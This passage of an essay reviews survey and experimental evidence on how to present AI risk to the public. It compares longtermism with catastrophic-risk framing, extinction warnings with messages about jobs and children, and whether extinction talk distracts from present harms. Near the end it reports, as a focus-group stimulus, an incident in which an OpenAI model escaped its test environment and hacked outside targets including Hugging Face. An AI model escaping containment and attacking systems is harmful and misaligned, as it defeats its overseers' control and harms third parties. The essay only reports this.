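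The students' answers about extinction fit Zabel's argument less well. After reading a short text that mentioned Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of catastrophe this century, 51 per cent of them put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more. Yet 48 per cent of that group, about a quarter of all the students, did not consider reducing the risk a global priority. Zabel had supposed that people who accepted that the risk was large and near would need no further philosophical argument. Perhaps many of the students were only repeating a number they had just seen. Students who did consider reducing existential risk a priority also tended to agree with EA, so the two messages may appeal to many of the same people.

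Two years later, in spring 2024, the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 250 EAs and 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that only about 25 per cent of the EAs agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, though they had expected more than 40 per cent of their fellow EAs to agree. This suggests that joining EA was never a reliable sign of longtermism. However, the EA sample left out people doing technical alignment work, and longtermism may have led some of them to that work. Both groups answered advertisements on EA and AI safety forums, so neither is a random sample. When a critic objected that highly engaged EAs do favour longtermist causes, AE Studio replied that almost everyone in its sample was highly engaged.

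The alignment researchers valued compassion less and liberty more than the EAs did. That fits the idea that they have different motives, but a questionnaire about moral values cannot establish why someone took a job. About 60 per cent of the researchers had been in the field for less than two years, so they joined around the time of the 2022 debate or later. That made them good people to ask whether they worried mainly about present or future lives, but the survey did not include that question.

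The MIT organiser had the impression that a large share, perhaps most, of the people working full time on existential risk from AI are not motivated mainly by impartial altruism. Zabel's impression was that a surprising number had come through EA. Both could be right, because somebody can discover the problem at an EA meeting and keep working on it out of fear or curiosity. Vanessa, a commenter on Zabel's post, had made preventing an AI catastrophe her life's mission but was not a longtermist. She was worried that "we are all going to die". She considered the death of 99.99 per cent of humanity about as bad as extinction, which a longtermist would not. She was also happy to recruit talented people who simply found the mathematics interesting.

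The best figures on careers come from BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course*, which traces 342 people accepted onto the course. When they applied, 18 of them (5 per cent) worked on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 (37 per cent) did so more or less full time. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already hoped to work in the field, and BlueDot says the course helped them find suitable jobs sooner. It estimates that the other 20 would not be working on AI safety without the course. At roughly £440 per student, the course cost about £7,500 for each of those 20 people.

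BlueDot based the figure of 20 on applicants' earlier plans and their own later accounts, without a comparison group. The follow-up is also weak evidence about recruiting without EA, because an EA organisation was running the course when these people joined. And we can't tell from the number of people who entered AI safety why they did, or what would make them leave.

### Whether the recruits will change course

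That last question troubled Zabel's critics most, as it had troubled MacAskill in 2022. The commenter who had mentioned the incentive not to disagree with funders said that if early EAs had promoted only effective charities, the movement might have taken much longer to notice AI, which Nanda had already acknowledged. Another commenter, Jelle Donders, thought, like MacAskill, that people recruited only to fight existential risk would have little reason to move on if something else became more important. He also feared that a movement built on one danger would become dogmatic.

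Zabel anticipated this objection and replied that transformative AI would probably keep looking like a plausible near-term danger. She did describe one way recruits might come to disagree with EAs. If AI systems turned out to have experiences, their welfare could matter more than preventing them from pursuing the wrong goals, and the two aims might conflict. A recruit who cared only about human survival would then be less helpful to someone with EA values. She thought this possibility was worth watching for but did not outweigh the benefits of reaching more people.

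Nobody appears to have tested whether people recruited without EA are worse at changing their minds. Nick Laing, who doubted that fear alone would inspire lasting commitment, suggested starting a group without EAs and seeing how it fared. The separate student groups come close to this. But a fair test would follow people from both kinds of group for years and compare what they did when new evidence weakened the case for their work. AI's rapid progress has given people in both kinds of group little reason to leave so far. In the meantime, a study could look at smaller changes, such as whether people give up a line of research that isn't working.

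The MIT organiser had the tentative impression that the most involved students asked how to reduce the risk as much as possible, rather than which problem was the most fun. But the organiser admitted that AI safety groups had emphasised careful truth-seeking less, and worried that some recruits would leave too easily. A person who joins mainly to save their own life may realise that one researcher barely changes the odds, and find a better use for their time.

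EA does not guarantee open-mindedness either. A member of one university EA group complained that the other members did very little to compare causes for themselves. Koehler, of 80,000 Hours, saw some worrying signs that people focused on AI safety were losing sight of the wider good they had set out to do, but had also met some who questioned whether the field's favoured plans were best for the world.

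The same question applies to 80,000 Hours itself. After the 2025 announcement, a reader called untanglerfish asked it to commit to returning to a broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours has since pushed back its forecast and now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%. It has kept its focus on AGI, which is reasonable, since a delay of a few years hardly removes the danger. But it still says on its website only that it plans to identify signs that the strategy is going wrong.

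## Survey tests of the word and idea of longtermism

Nanda, Alexander, MacAskill and Zabel had to guess how newcomers would react to longtermism, mostly from what they had seen among people they met. In November 2024 Rethink Priorities published *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, a report on three pilot studies, two with American adults and one with British adults. Two of the studies included longtermism, and in both people liked it less than the alternatives. They much preferred "global catastrophic risk reduction", a term close to the name Open Philanthropy had already adopted for its portfolio.

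The data came late partly because no organisation had enough reason to pay for it alone. The Rethink Priorities survey team had tested many messages for EA organisations, but more than 80 per cent of its projects were private commissions, and it could share few of the results. In *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, an appeal for funding, the team's manager David Moss explained that an organisation would pay to test its own advertisements, but that many organisations would find a study of the movement's general vocabulary slightly useful without needing it. Individual donors gave the first money and Open Philanthropy supplied the rest. Open Philanthropy had renamed its portfolio in 2023, before the team ran these studies, so the results can't have prompted the change. But it had commissioned earlier private work from the same team and may have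 known more than outsiders did.

### Two ways to describe AI safety

In the first study, about 1,400 US adults read one-sentence descriptions of eight causes, without the causes' names. They rated how much they would like a movement that promoted giving resources to each cause, on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". Rethink Priorities wrote a moderate and a controversial description of each cause and randomly chose which one each person saw, so about 700 people rated each description.

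The moderate description of AI risk was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The controversial one was about preventing threats from AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity".

People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, but the gap varied widely between causes. It was large for factory farming and digital sentience (the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally), and there was hardly any gap for climate change and pandemics. Rethink Priorities didn't mention AI in either group, which suggests a moderate gap.

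The controversial pandemic description also warned of the "destruction of humanity", but people liked it as much as the mild one. So talk of human extinction does not put people off on every subject. Rethink Priorities suggested that Covid had made such warnings about disease sound less alarmist. The two pandemic descriptions may also have been too similar to produce a difference.

The two AI descriptions differ in more than the mention of extinction. The moderate one describes a good outcome and how to reach it, while the controversial one describes a threat but no way to address it. Rethink Priorities said it would need larger studies to find out whether people had reacted to the word "extinction" or to something else.

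Neither description mentions future generations or gives a date, so the study tested how alarming a description of AI work should be, rather than whether to appeal to present or future lives. Nanda and Alexander wanted to open with extinction, and the study is some evidence against that. But their pitch also included a probability and a personal threat, which neither description contained.

### The word, the description and both together

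In the second study, Rethink Priorities tried to separate dislike of a word from dislike of the idea behind it. It divided about 2,100 US adults into three groups. The first group of 690 rated terms alone and was told to judge only the words and not to look anything up. The second group of 696 rated descriptions without the terms, and the third group of 710 saw both together.

Rethink Priorities tested nine items, including effective altruism, "effective giving", "existential risk reduction" and "existential security". It also included "positive action", a vague phrase that few people would object to, for comparison. It described longtermism as the view that a key moral priority is to make the distant future go better, and said that this future was "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away".

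Adding a description made people more positive about essentially every term except longtermism, mainly because more people gave a neutral rating when they saw only the term. People rated longtermism poorly as a word, as an idea and as both together, so its unfamiliar name was not the only problem. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did well even without a description, just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving".

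MacAskill guessed in 2019 that most people would find the milder form of longtermism attractive. Rethink Priorities tested that form, and it came last. He may have been right that the strong form would do worse, but respondents didn't rate it.

A low average could hide a small group of enthusiasts, and a movement that needs a few thousand committed people could do well with an idea that most people dislike. Rethink Priorities also asked respondents which item they liked most and which they liked least. Respondents chose longtermism most often as their least favourite and least often as their favourite. That counts against the existence of such a group, though only relative to the other items on the list.

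The comparison with catastrophic risk is less direct than it looks. The description of global catastrophic risk reduction lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology without saying why they matter. Someone could favor it out of concern for their own life, for their grandchildren or for people in the year 30,000. The description of longtermism gives a moral reason and mentions no dangers. People who preferred the description of catastrophic risk reduction may have preferred a list of threats to a philosophical claim, whatever they thought about future generations. The nine items did not include the argument from present lives.

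### Ideas compared with causes

In the third study, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 1,200 UK adults to find out whether people prefer broad ideas, such as effective altruism, or particular causes, such as pandemic preparedness. Everyone read the names and descriptions of seven items and rated them on the same seven-point scale. Rethink Priorities weighted the sample by how people had voted in the 2024 general election, which dates the study to that summer.

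AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. The middle of the scale is 4, so on average people mildly liked longtermism, though less than the others.

A reader asked how to interpret such gaps. A gap of 0.8 is huge if almost everyone answers between 5 and 6, but much less impressive if answers are spread over the whole scale. Rethink Priorities replied with a second measure, the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen respondent rates one item above another.

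| Items compared | Gap in average rating | Probability of superiority |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety over global catastrophic risk reduction | 0.05 | about 51% |
| AI safety over effective giving | 0.35 | 61% |
| Effective giving over longtermism | 0.90 | around 70% |
| AI safety over longtermism | 1.25 | about 78% |

If people had no preference between two items, the figure would be 50 per cent. At 78 per cent, a person who had to choose between AI safety and longtermism would be expected to choose AI safety nearly four times out of five. The figure does not mean that 78 per cent of people like AI safety, or that the other 22 per cent prefer longtermism. Many people probably rated both items equally. If ties count as half for each side, the figure could come from 65 per cent who rated AI safety higher, 26 per cent who rated the two equally and 9 per cent who rated longtermism higher.

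Rethink Priorities also asked which item people would most like to learn more about. Global catastrophic risk reduction came first, with AI safety close behind, and longtermism was last again. Pandemic preparedness did fairly badly on this question although people liked it, perhaps because they felt they knew enough about it after Covid. Since longtermists already put so much of their effort into AI and pandemics, Rethink Priorities suggested that it might be better to promote work on those causes, or on catastrophic risk in general, directly rather than through longtermism.

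Respondents showed no clear preference for causes over ideas. They liked global catastrophic risk reduction, a broad category, about as much as AI safety. They rated climate change action, a specific and well-known cause, about the same as effective altruism.

The high rating for AI safety also depends on its description. *Would UK respondents like “effective giving” or “AI safety” more?*, which gives the exact wording, shows that the British respondents read the first study's moderate sentence about research and regulation. Making a technology safe is hard to object to, and someone who gave that sentence a 6 might have reacted quite differently to Alexander's warning that AI "might kill you and everyone you know". In one later test of AI messages, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), existential risk was the weakest theme.

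### What the traders expected

Survey results often look obvious once people know them. Before publishing these results, Moss tested whether they were obvious by setting up six markets on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on the answers to questions. He used only comparisons where he already knew the difference was statistically significant.

| Question | Traders' favourite | Result |
|---|---|---|
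| Effective giving or AI safety? (UK) | Effective giving, 72% | AI safety |
| Effective altruism or global catastrophic risk reduction? (UK) | Effective altruism, 67% | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| Effective giving or pandemic preparedness? (UK) | Effective giving, 62% | Pandemic preparedness |
| Which would more people want to learn about, AI safety or pandemic preparedness? (UK) | Pandemic preparedness, 67% | AI safety |
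| The term "existential security" or "global catastrophic risk reduction"? (US) | Global catastrophic risk reduction, 67% | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| The term "longtermism" or "existential risk reduction"? (US) | Existential risk reduction, 70% | Existential risk reduction |

The traders were wrong on four of the six questions, but this is limited evidence that their probabilities were inaccurate. If the probabilities had been accurate and the questions independent, the traders would have got about four right on average, but two or fewer right about one time in eleven. The markets were also tiny. *Would UK respondents like “effective altruism” or “Global catastrophic risk reduction” more?* seems to have had only 13 traders, and the largest market with a known count only 33.

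All four errors were about the British study. In three, the traders expected people to prefer the general language of effective altruism to descriptions of work against a danger, and in the fourth they underestimated people's curiosity about AI. One trader who bet on effective giving thought the description of AI safety sounded like pumping more money into AI and noted that it did not mention job security. The traders were surprised by how much people liked AI safety, but on the only question about longtermism they correctly expected the public to dislike the word.

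Several participants in the 2022 debate would probably have made the same mistake. MacAskill thought many people hated the idea of AI risk, and others with experience of EA courses had found it harder to persuade people of the claims about AI than of longtermism.

### Grandchildren and distant centuries

These results seem to conflict with the earlier Rethink Priorities test that MacAskill had cited in favour of longtermism. In his comment on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, he listed the three messages that did best. One used the pandemic to argue for preparing for other risks to "humanity's long-term future". Another said that any given threat might be unlikely in a single year, but that the odds of "your children or grandchildren" facing one were uncomfortably high. The third said it was important to ensure a good future for our children's children and their children.

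That test was one of the private commissions, and MacAskill gave neither the sample size nor the scores, so readers cannot tell how far ahead these messages were. Two of the three are warnings of danger at least as much as appeals on behalf of the future, and could easily count as evidence for Alexander's side.

Even so, the results do not contradict those of 2024, since people may well care about the next century and much less about the year 4000. The most far-sighted of the three messages extends to great-great-grandchildren. With thirty years to a generation, a 40-year-old today might have great-great-grandchildren born about 80 years from now, slightly short of the hundred years at which Greaves and MacAskill begin the far future. The later studies described longtermism as concerning people hundreds to thousands of years away.

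Besides being closer in time, grandchildren are family rather than strangers. The successful messages also called for preparing for dangers or wanting a good future, whereas the later description called for accepting a "key moral priority". When a reader asked why longtermism had done so much worse than catastrophic risk, Rethink Priorities gave several possible reasons, including the abstract description, the explicit mention of thousands of years, and the "ism", which makes the word sound like an ideology. In the earlier test of names for the risks, "long-term risk" and "global catastrophic risk" did much better than "existential risk". This is some support for the last suggestion, since people apparently did not object to the words "long-term".

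Nobody has yet changed one of these features while keeping the others the same. Researchers could easily do this by showing some people the existing description of longtermism and others a version in which "hundreds or thousands of years away" becomes "a hundred years away". A third group could read about great-grandchildren instead of the long-term future.

If distance turns out to be the main problem, advocates could appeal on behalf of grandchildren who are not yet born, an option that the 2022 debate mostly overlooked. These grandchildren don't count under a strict person-affecting view, but the appeal doesn't depend on Bostrom's billions of years either. Anyone who expects an AI catastrophe this century can make this appeal sincerely.

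### The idea without the word

Other surveys asked about concern for future people without using the word "longtermism". In an undated pilot, Rethink Priorities' *Longtermism summary*, people rated two short arguments. The first was that we have a special obligation to people who are alive and in need today. The second was that humanity could last for thousands or millions of years, so most people may live in the distant future, and influencing how well that future goes matters "much more" than anything else. On average, people agreed with the first argument. Their responses to the second centred on the midpoint, perhaps because they were unsure what to make of it.

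The test was rather unfair to longtermism. The first argument includes the emotive claim that it would be "heartless" to ignore people who need help today, while the second is the strong form of longtermism, which even many longtermists find hard to accept. The first argument also differs from the present-lives argument for AI work. It is closer to Torres's complaint, and someone who agrees with it might well want the money to go to poverty relief.

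The pilot also measured two attitudes that might lead people to reject longtermism. One was the belief that people alive now should come first, which Rethink Priorities called presentism. The other was pessimism about our ability to influence the distant future, measured with statements such as that trying to shape events thousands of years from now would waste resources. Both attitudes helped predict whether people wanted the government to spend money on schools and hospitals or on reducing threats that might destroy humanity. People who are pessimistic about influencing the distant future may care about future generations but think they can do nothing useful for them. Evidence that AI could cause extinction soon, and that work now could prevent it, might persuade them more than an argument about the moral worth of future people.

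One statement used to measure presentism is that government should focus on "people alive now and their children" instead of people in the distant future. Somebody moved by an appeal to their children could easily agree with it, so a person can score high on presentism and still like the messages MacAskill quoted.

Rethink Priorities had also tried to measure person-affecting views separately, but had little success because people found the questions very hard to understand. Philosophers treat the distinction between making people happy and creating happy people as central to the ethics of extinction. If most of the public has no settled opinion on this distinction, few people are likely to accept or reject AI work because of it.

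Surveys that asked people to compare present and future people directly usually found more support for prioritising present people. Rethink Priorities analysed two samples for the charity analysts SoGive and reported the results in a comment on *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*. Between 47 and 61 per cent thought it more important to prioritise people now than to treat future people as equals, and 18 to 34 per cent preferred equal treatment.

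Academic psychologists have given a more encouraging account. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) write that longtermist ideals "have a foothold in the general population", and that people who score highly on their scale of longtermist beliefs are more motivated to leave a legacy. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of concern for future generations and used it to look for people who care strongly and equally about near and distant generations. The more and less encouraging accounts could both be right. If a fifth or a third of the public wants to treat future people as equals, longtermism has a foothold even though most people don't share the view.

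*The long term future an attitude survey*, from research for MacAskill's book, concluded that people generally view some of the core ideas of longtermism favourably. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because respondents answered just after reading two passages that argued for those ideas. A critic suggested the narrower conclusion that people who have just read favourable articles accept some of the ideas, "at least temporarily".

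Younger people were somewhat more receptive in most of these surveys. In both the American and British studies of 2024, longtermism did relatively better among younger respondents, though still badly compared with the other items. In the undated pilot, the youngest people supported the longtermist argument most strongly, and SoGive found that people aged 55 to 64 were especially likely to favour the present. There were few respondents at either end of the age range, so the evidence there is thin. In Britain the young also gave higher ratings to effective altruism, effective giving and climate action, so part of the pattern may be general support for such causes. An EA group at a university could expect a better reception for longtermism than the national averages suggest, but these results are no reason to open with longtermism rather than catastrophic risk.

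### Liking, persuading and recruiting

Rethink Priorities asked people how much they liked certain words and ideas. It did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, gave money or joined a group, and it warned that people might respond differently to an actual invitation to join a movement. What people say they will do can differ greatly from what they do, as it did for the New York University students who said they would sign up for a newsletter. People could also dislike reading a warning that AI may kill everyone and still be convinced by it, or rate "AI safety" a 6 and never think about it again.

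Another problem is that each person rated several items and probably judged each one partly against the others. Somebody who would have given longtermism a 5 on its own might have given it a 4 alongside pandemic preparedness. Asking everyone about all the items makes differences easier to detect, but it can exaggerate how much a label would matter to a person who encountered only one. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that to estimate that effect, researchers would have to show each person a single label and ask whether they were interested. The AI descriptions in the first study largely avoid this problem because nobody saw both.

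Most AI safety organisations also don't need to win over the public. Moskovitz and Tuna paid for much of the field, and public opinion had little bearing on their decision. In a 2020 survey of people in EA, Moss and Schmiess found that those more engaged in the movement were more supportive of longtermist causes. People may become longtermists after they join, or those who already like the idea may stay longer and do more. Either way, a word that puts off a representative sample of adults may still suit a talk to committed members.

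The national average is much more relevant to anyone who needs wide support, such as a campaign for regulation or someone writing a popular book. MacAskill was trying to reach a wide audience in 2022, so the results count more against his choice of word than against a philosopher's use of it in a seminar. They count less against his deeper argument that people who share only your conclusions will leave when circumstances change, because the surveys recorded only first reactions.

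Rethink Priorities cautioned readers against changing their minds too much because of the pilots, which could detect only fairly large differences. It had tested only a few terms and short descriptions, so it said some longtermist arguments might still do better than arguments about catastrophic risk. It also said it was not asking advocates to disguise their true beliefs, a worry Barnes had raised about the funders' new names.

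### Tests since 2024

In later work by the same team, *Framing EA* (Moss, 2025) reported on a survey of 1,453 US adults about slogans for effective altruism. Slogans containing "doing good better", the title of MacAskill's first book, attracted less support and curiosity than the others. Because the slogans differed in several ways, the team ran a second survey of 1,006 people, using pairs of slogans that were identical except for "do good better" or "do the most good". "Do the most good" again did better. No one has run a similar follow-up on the longtermism result, changing only the disputed words.

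Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse* surveyed many more people, about 5,600 US adults, between February and April 2025. It covered attitudes to ten areas of philanthropy, including existential risk, and concerns about AI, but it was designed to track opinion rather than to compare names for the same work. In his later updates on the project, Moss said the next studies would probably compare messages about AI with messages about effective altruism in general. He did not mention repeating the comparison with longtermism.

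The finding that the public dislikes longtermism still depends mainly on the two pilots from 2024, one American and one British. Their results agree, which makes a chance result unlikely. But both described longtermism with the same sentence, so a flaw in its wording could have affected both results.

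## Experiments comparing extinction messages with other messages

Psychologists and campaigners have run experiments comparing extinction with smaller catastrophes, everyday public priorities, and AI's effects on jobs and children. These experiments come closer than the Rethink Priorities surveys to testing Alexander's warning that AI could kill the reader. But nobody appears to have compared a warning of death with an appeal on behalf of future generations, which was the choice debated in 2022.

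### How bad extinction seems

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him and see a bigger difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people than between that war and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. They chose 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make it more plausible that humanity could recover.

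People first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80 per cent of people dying or that between 80 and 100 per cent dying. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, so someone who only counts deaths should choose it, while someone who cares mainly about the lost future should choose the second. Other groups answered the same questions about altered versions of the scenario.

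| Version of the scenario | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

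Each figure is the share of participants who thought the second difference was greater. The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The figures exclude anyone who ranked the outcomes in a different order, including a third of the students who read the plain version.

So without prompting, most people judged a catastrophe roughly in line with the argument from present lives. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, though, 78 per cent called extinction bad, and most felt strongly that it needed to be prevented.

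But a reminder of only a few sentences about long-term consequences doubled the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad, among both British and American adults. Many people seem not to have thought about the lost future until somebody mentioned it. This is somewhat encouraging for advocates of the argument from future generations, though the scenario did not involve AI and participants did not have to support or pay for anything.

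Schubert and colleagues suggest that seeing extinction as uniquely bad may be a key motive for devoting oneself to preventing it. The last column is weak evidence for this, because they recruited that group through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, where many had probably already come across Parfit's example. Some may have learned to think this way after taking up the cause. Only 28 people in this group gave the expected ranking after reading the plain version.

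### How high a priority it gets

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked how much priority people would give to preventing extinction from any cause. They ran four studies in the United States and one in China between 2022 and 2024.

Support for prioritising extinction risk depended heavily on whether people had to compare it with other issues. When asked only about extinction, 63 per cent of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes.

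Respondents ranked extinction low even though they thought it was possible. The median American put the chance of extinction in the next hundred years at 5 per cent, and the median among 143 Chinese respondents was 15 per cent. But the median American thought extinction should come first only if the chance reached 30 per cent, and the median Chinese respondent said 40 per cent.

This is awkward for Nanda's view that a 1 per cent chance of extinction is enough to justify the work, because about three-quarters of the people in these surveys already put the chance at least that high. However, Nanda wanted people to support the work, which is easier than ranking it above everything else. The median American guessed that the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing extinction risks and thought it should spend 11 per cent.

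Two experiments tested ways to change people's priorities. The first, with 1,000 Americans, asked half of them to start by considering a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million, and to say how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. Answering this first lowered the median probability they required for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. But it had no detectable effect on their choices between preventing extinction and five everyday issues such as healthcare and education.

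In the second experiment, half of 568 Americans took a 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected value. They practised multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, and Coleman and colleagues then told them to apply the method to extinction. Their priorities were the same as those of people who had no lesson, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5 per cent instead of 12. Bostrom's argument and Lifland's cost-per-life estimates both depend on this kind of multiplication, so the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade the public with such calculations.

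Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed, but the results of the two experiments give some reason to doubt it. Both used a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the everyday issue) to +3 (strongly favouring the prevention of extinction). People who received no intervention averaged 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, only two months later. Those in the second had just estimated how likely extinction was, while those in the first gave that estimate at the end. The two groups may also have differed, but a gap this large suggests that earlier questions can affect the answer.

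The studies don't show whose lives people had in mind. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously examine how much weight people give to those already alive. Of the reasons they listed for why extinction would be bad, the most popular were the loss of human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. This fits the earlier finding that people care about the lost future when somebody brings it up.

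### Jobs and children against extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* surveyed 1,063 US adults on 20 and 21 October 2025 to compare extinction with other reasons to worry about AI. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly selected messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. On average, a respondent saw each message about three times.

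Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores, and existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can pull down a theme's average. This happened to the mental health theme because respondents disliked the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that message, the theme's average rises to zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

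The wording matters even more for existential risk. The messages were similar in length, and the paper says this theme failed because it concerns "diffuse or long-term threats" without "immediate personal stakes". But Alexander recommended his warning because it was immediate and personal. If the three messages lacked those qualities, they did not test his advice. Weapons of mass destruction also did better than three other themes, so respondents did not reject every message about mass death. They may find a weapon easier to imagine than a machine that escapes human control.

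The paper also offers a psychological explanation. It argues that reminders of death make people defensive, so they notice a warning that everyone will die but then dismiss it. It acknowledges that it has no direct evidence of this for AI.

The survey asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, but respondents didn't have to do either. It also had no comparison group that saw no messages, so it can only rank the messages against each other. All of them might persuade many people, or hardly anyone.

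Messages about jobs may not mobilise people. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. In separate experiments in several countries, competing political narratives about AI's economic effects moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less likely to engage politically.

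Two of the authors work at the Seismic Foundation, one at the communications agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Populer's *Seismic Foundation* lists Seismic as a nonprofit, founded in 2025, that uses the media to raise awareness of AI risks. The paper names no funder. Seismic had promoted a similar conclusion before the message test. In Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, a press release about an earlier survey in five countries, Seismic's chief executive said people cared about AI because of its effects on their children, relationships, jobs and mental health.

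An organisation that had already chosen this strategy had an interest in finding that it worked. But the authors say that warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to see those warnings fail. The paper is a preprint, and no independent team has repeated the test yet.

The authors do not want campaigners to forget about extinction. They hope public anger about present harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they acknowledge that campaigns could stop at age restrictions on chatbots. A parent who joined to protect a child from a chatbot could also reasonably leave once it was safe for children, much as MacAskill had feared.

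### Whether extinction stories distract people

Critics say that campaigners who talk about extinction draw attention away from present harms. *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this criticism in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in total.

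The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about either existential threats from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. The first experiment, in February 2024, involved 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, involved 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, involved another 4,800 Americans.

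Headlines about extinction made people more likely to think AI could cause such a disaster, raising the average rating by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. People did not consistently become less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second experiment they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was only borderline significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

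Reading warnings about extinction also modestly raised belief in the danger, which is evidence against the idea that people simply dismiss such warnings. People in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, accepted the finding but objected to Hoes's description of existential risk as "sci-fi doom". It took the phrase as a sign that any bias she had was against the finding.

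Critics can still argue that talk of extinction distracts institutions, because a grant spent on one danger can't be spent on another, even if a reader can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes this distinction and notes that the experiments leave open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Participants also saw only five headlines in one sitting, which is much less exposure than years of news coverage.

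Hoes and Gilardi also recorded other outcomes, including whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development. Their main article focuses on beliefs about AI's risks and benefits and does not report the petition results, which would have been more relevant to campaigners.

### Messages tested in 2026

The most recent test suggests that a warning of catastrophe works better when it comes with a real incident. The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened to a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes scripts that began with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to catastrophe and regulation.

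In the first round, the script justified fear of catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of an OpenAI model escaping its test environment and hacking outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that the danger no longer seemed implausible to participants.

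Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It added an open admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced a weak claim that AI makes people stupid with a claim that it is dehumanising. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or their scores. The incident may well have caused the improvement, but showing this would require an experiment that changed only that part of the script.

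Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. If this pattern of support holds more widely, a campaign for these rules may not need to persuade anyone that AI could kill them. Support for more burdensome policies might depend on that worry, and the groups did not consider a long pause in AI development.

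Support for a policy also depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 57 per cent of US voters supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was to build it without AI-specific rules. When the alternative included compulsory safeguards, only 38 per cent supported the ban, even though the question added no new argument about the danger.

The public may also have become more willing to believe that AI could cause extinction since the October 2025 test. In a Politico poll of 2,064 US adults in September 2026, 17 per cent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). The poll followed highly publicised warnings from current and former Anthropic staff. It did not test messages, so it does not show which ones people found convincing,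 but campaigners should be cautious about relying on a ranking from before those warnings and the Hugging Face incident.

### Why the results disagree

Extinction headlines made people more concerned in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, which compared people who had read about extinction with people who had read nothing. Extinction was the least motivating theme in a later test that compared it with messages about jobs and children. Both results can be true, because a message can raise concern compared with no message and still motivate people less than other messages do.

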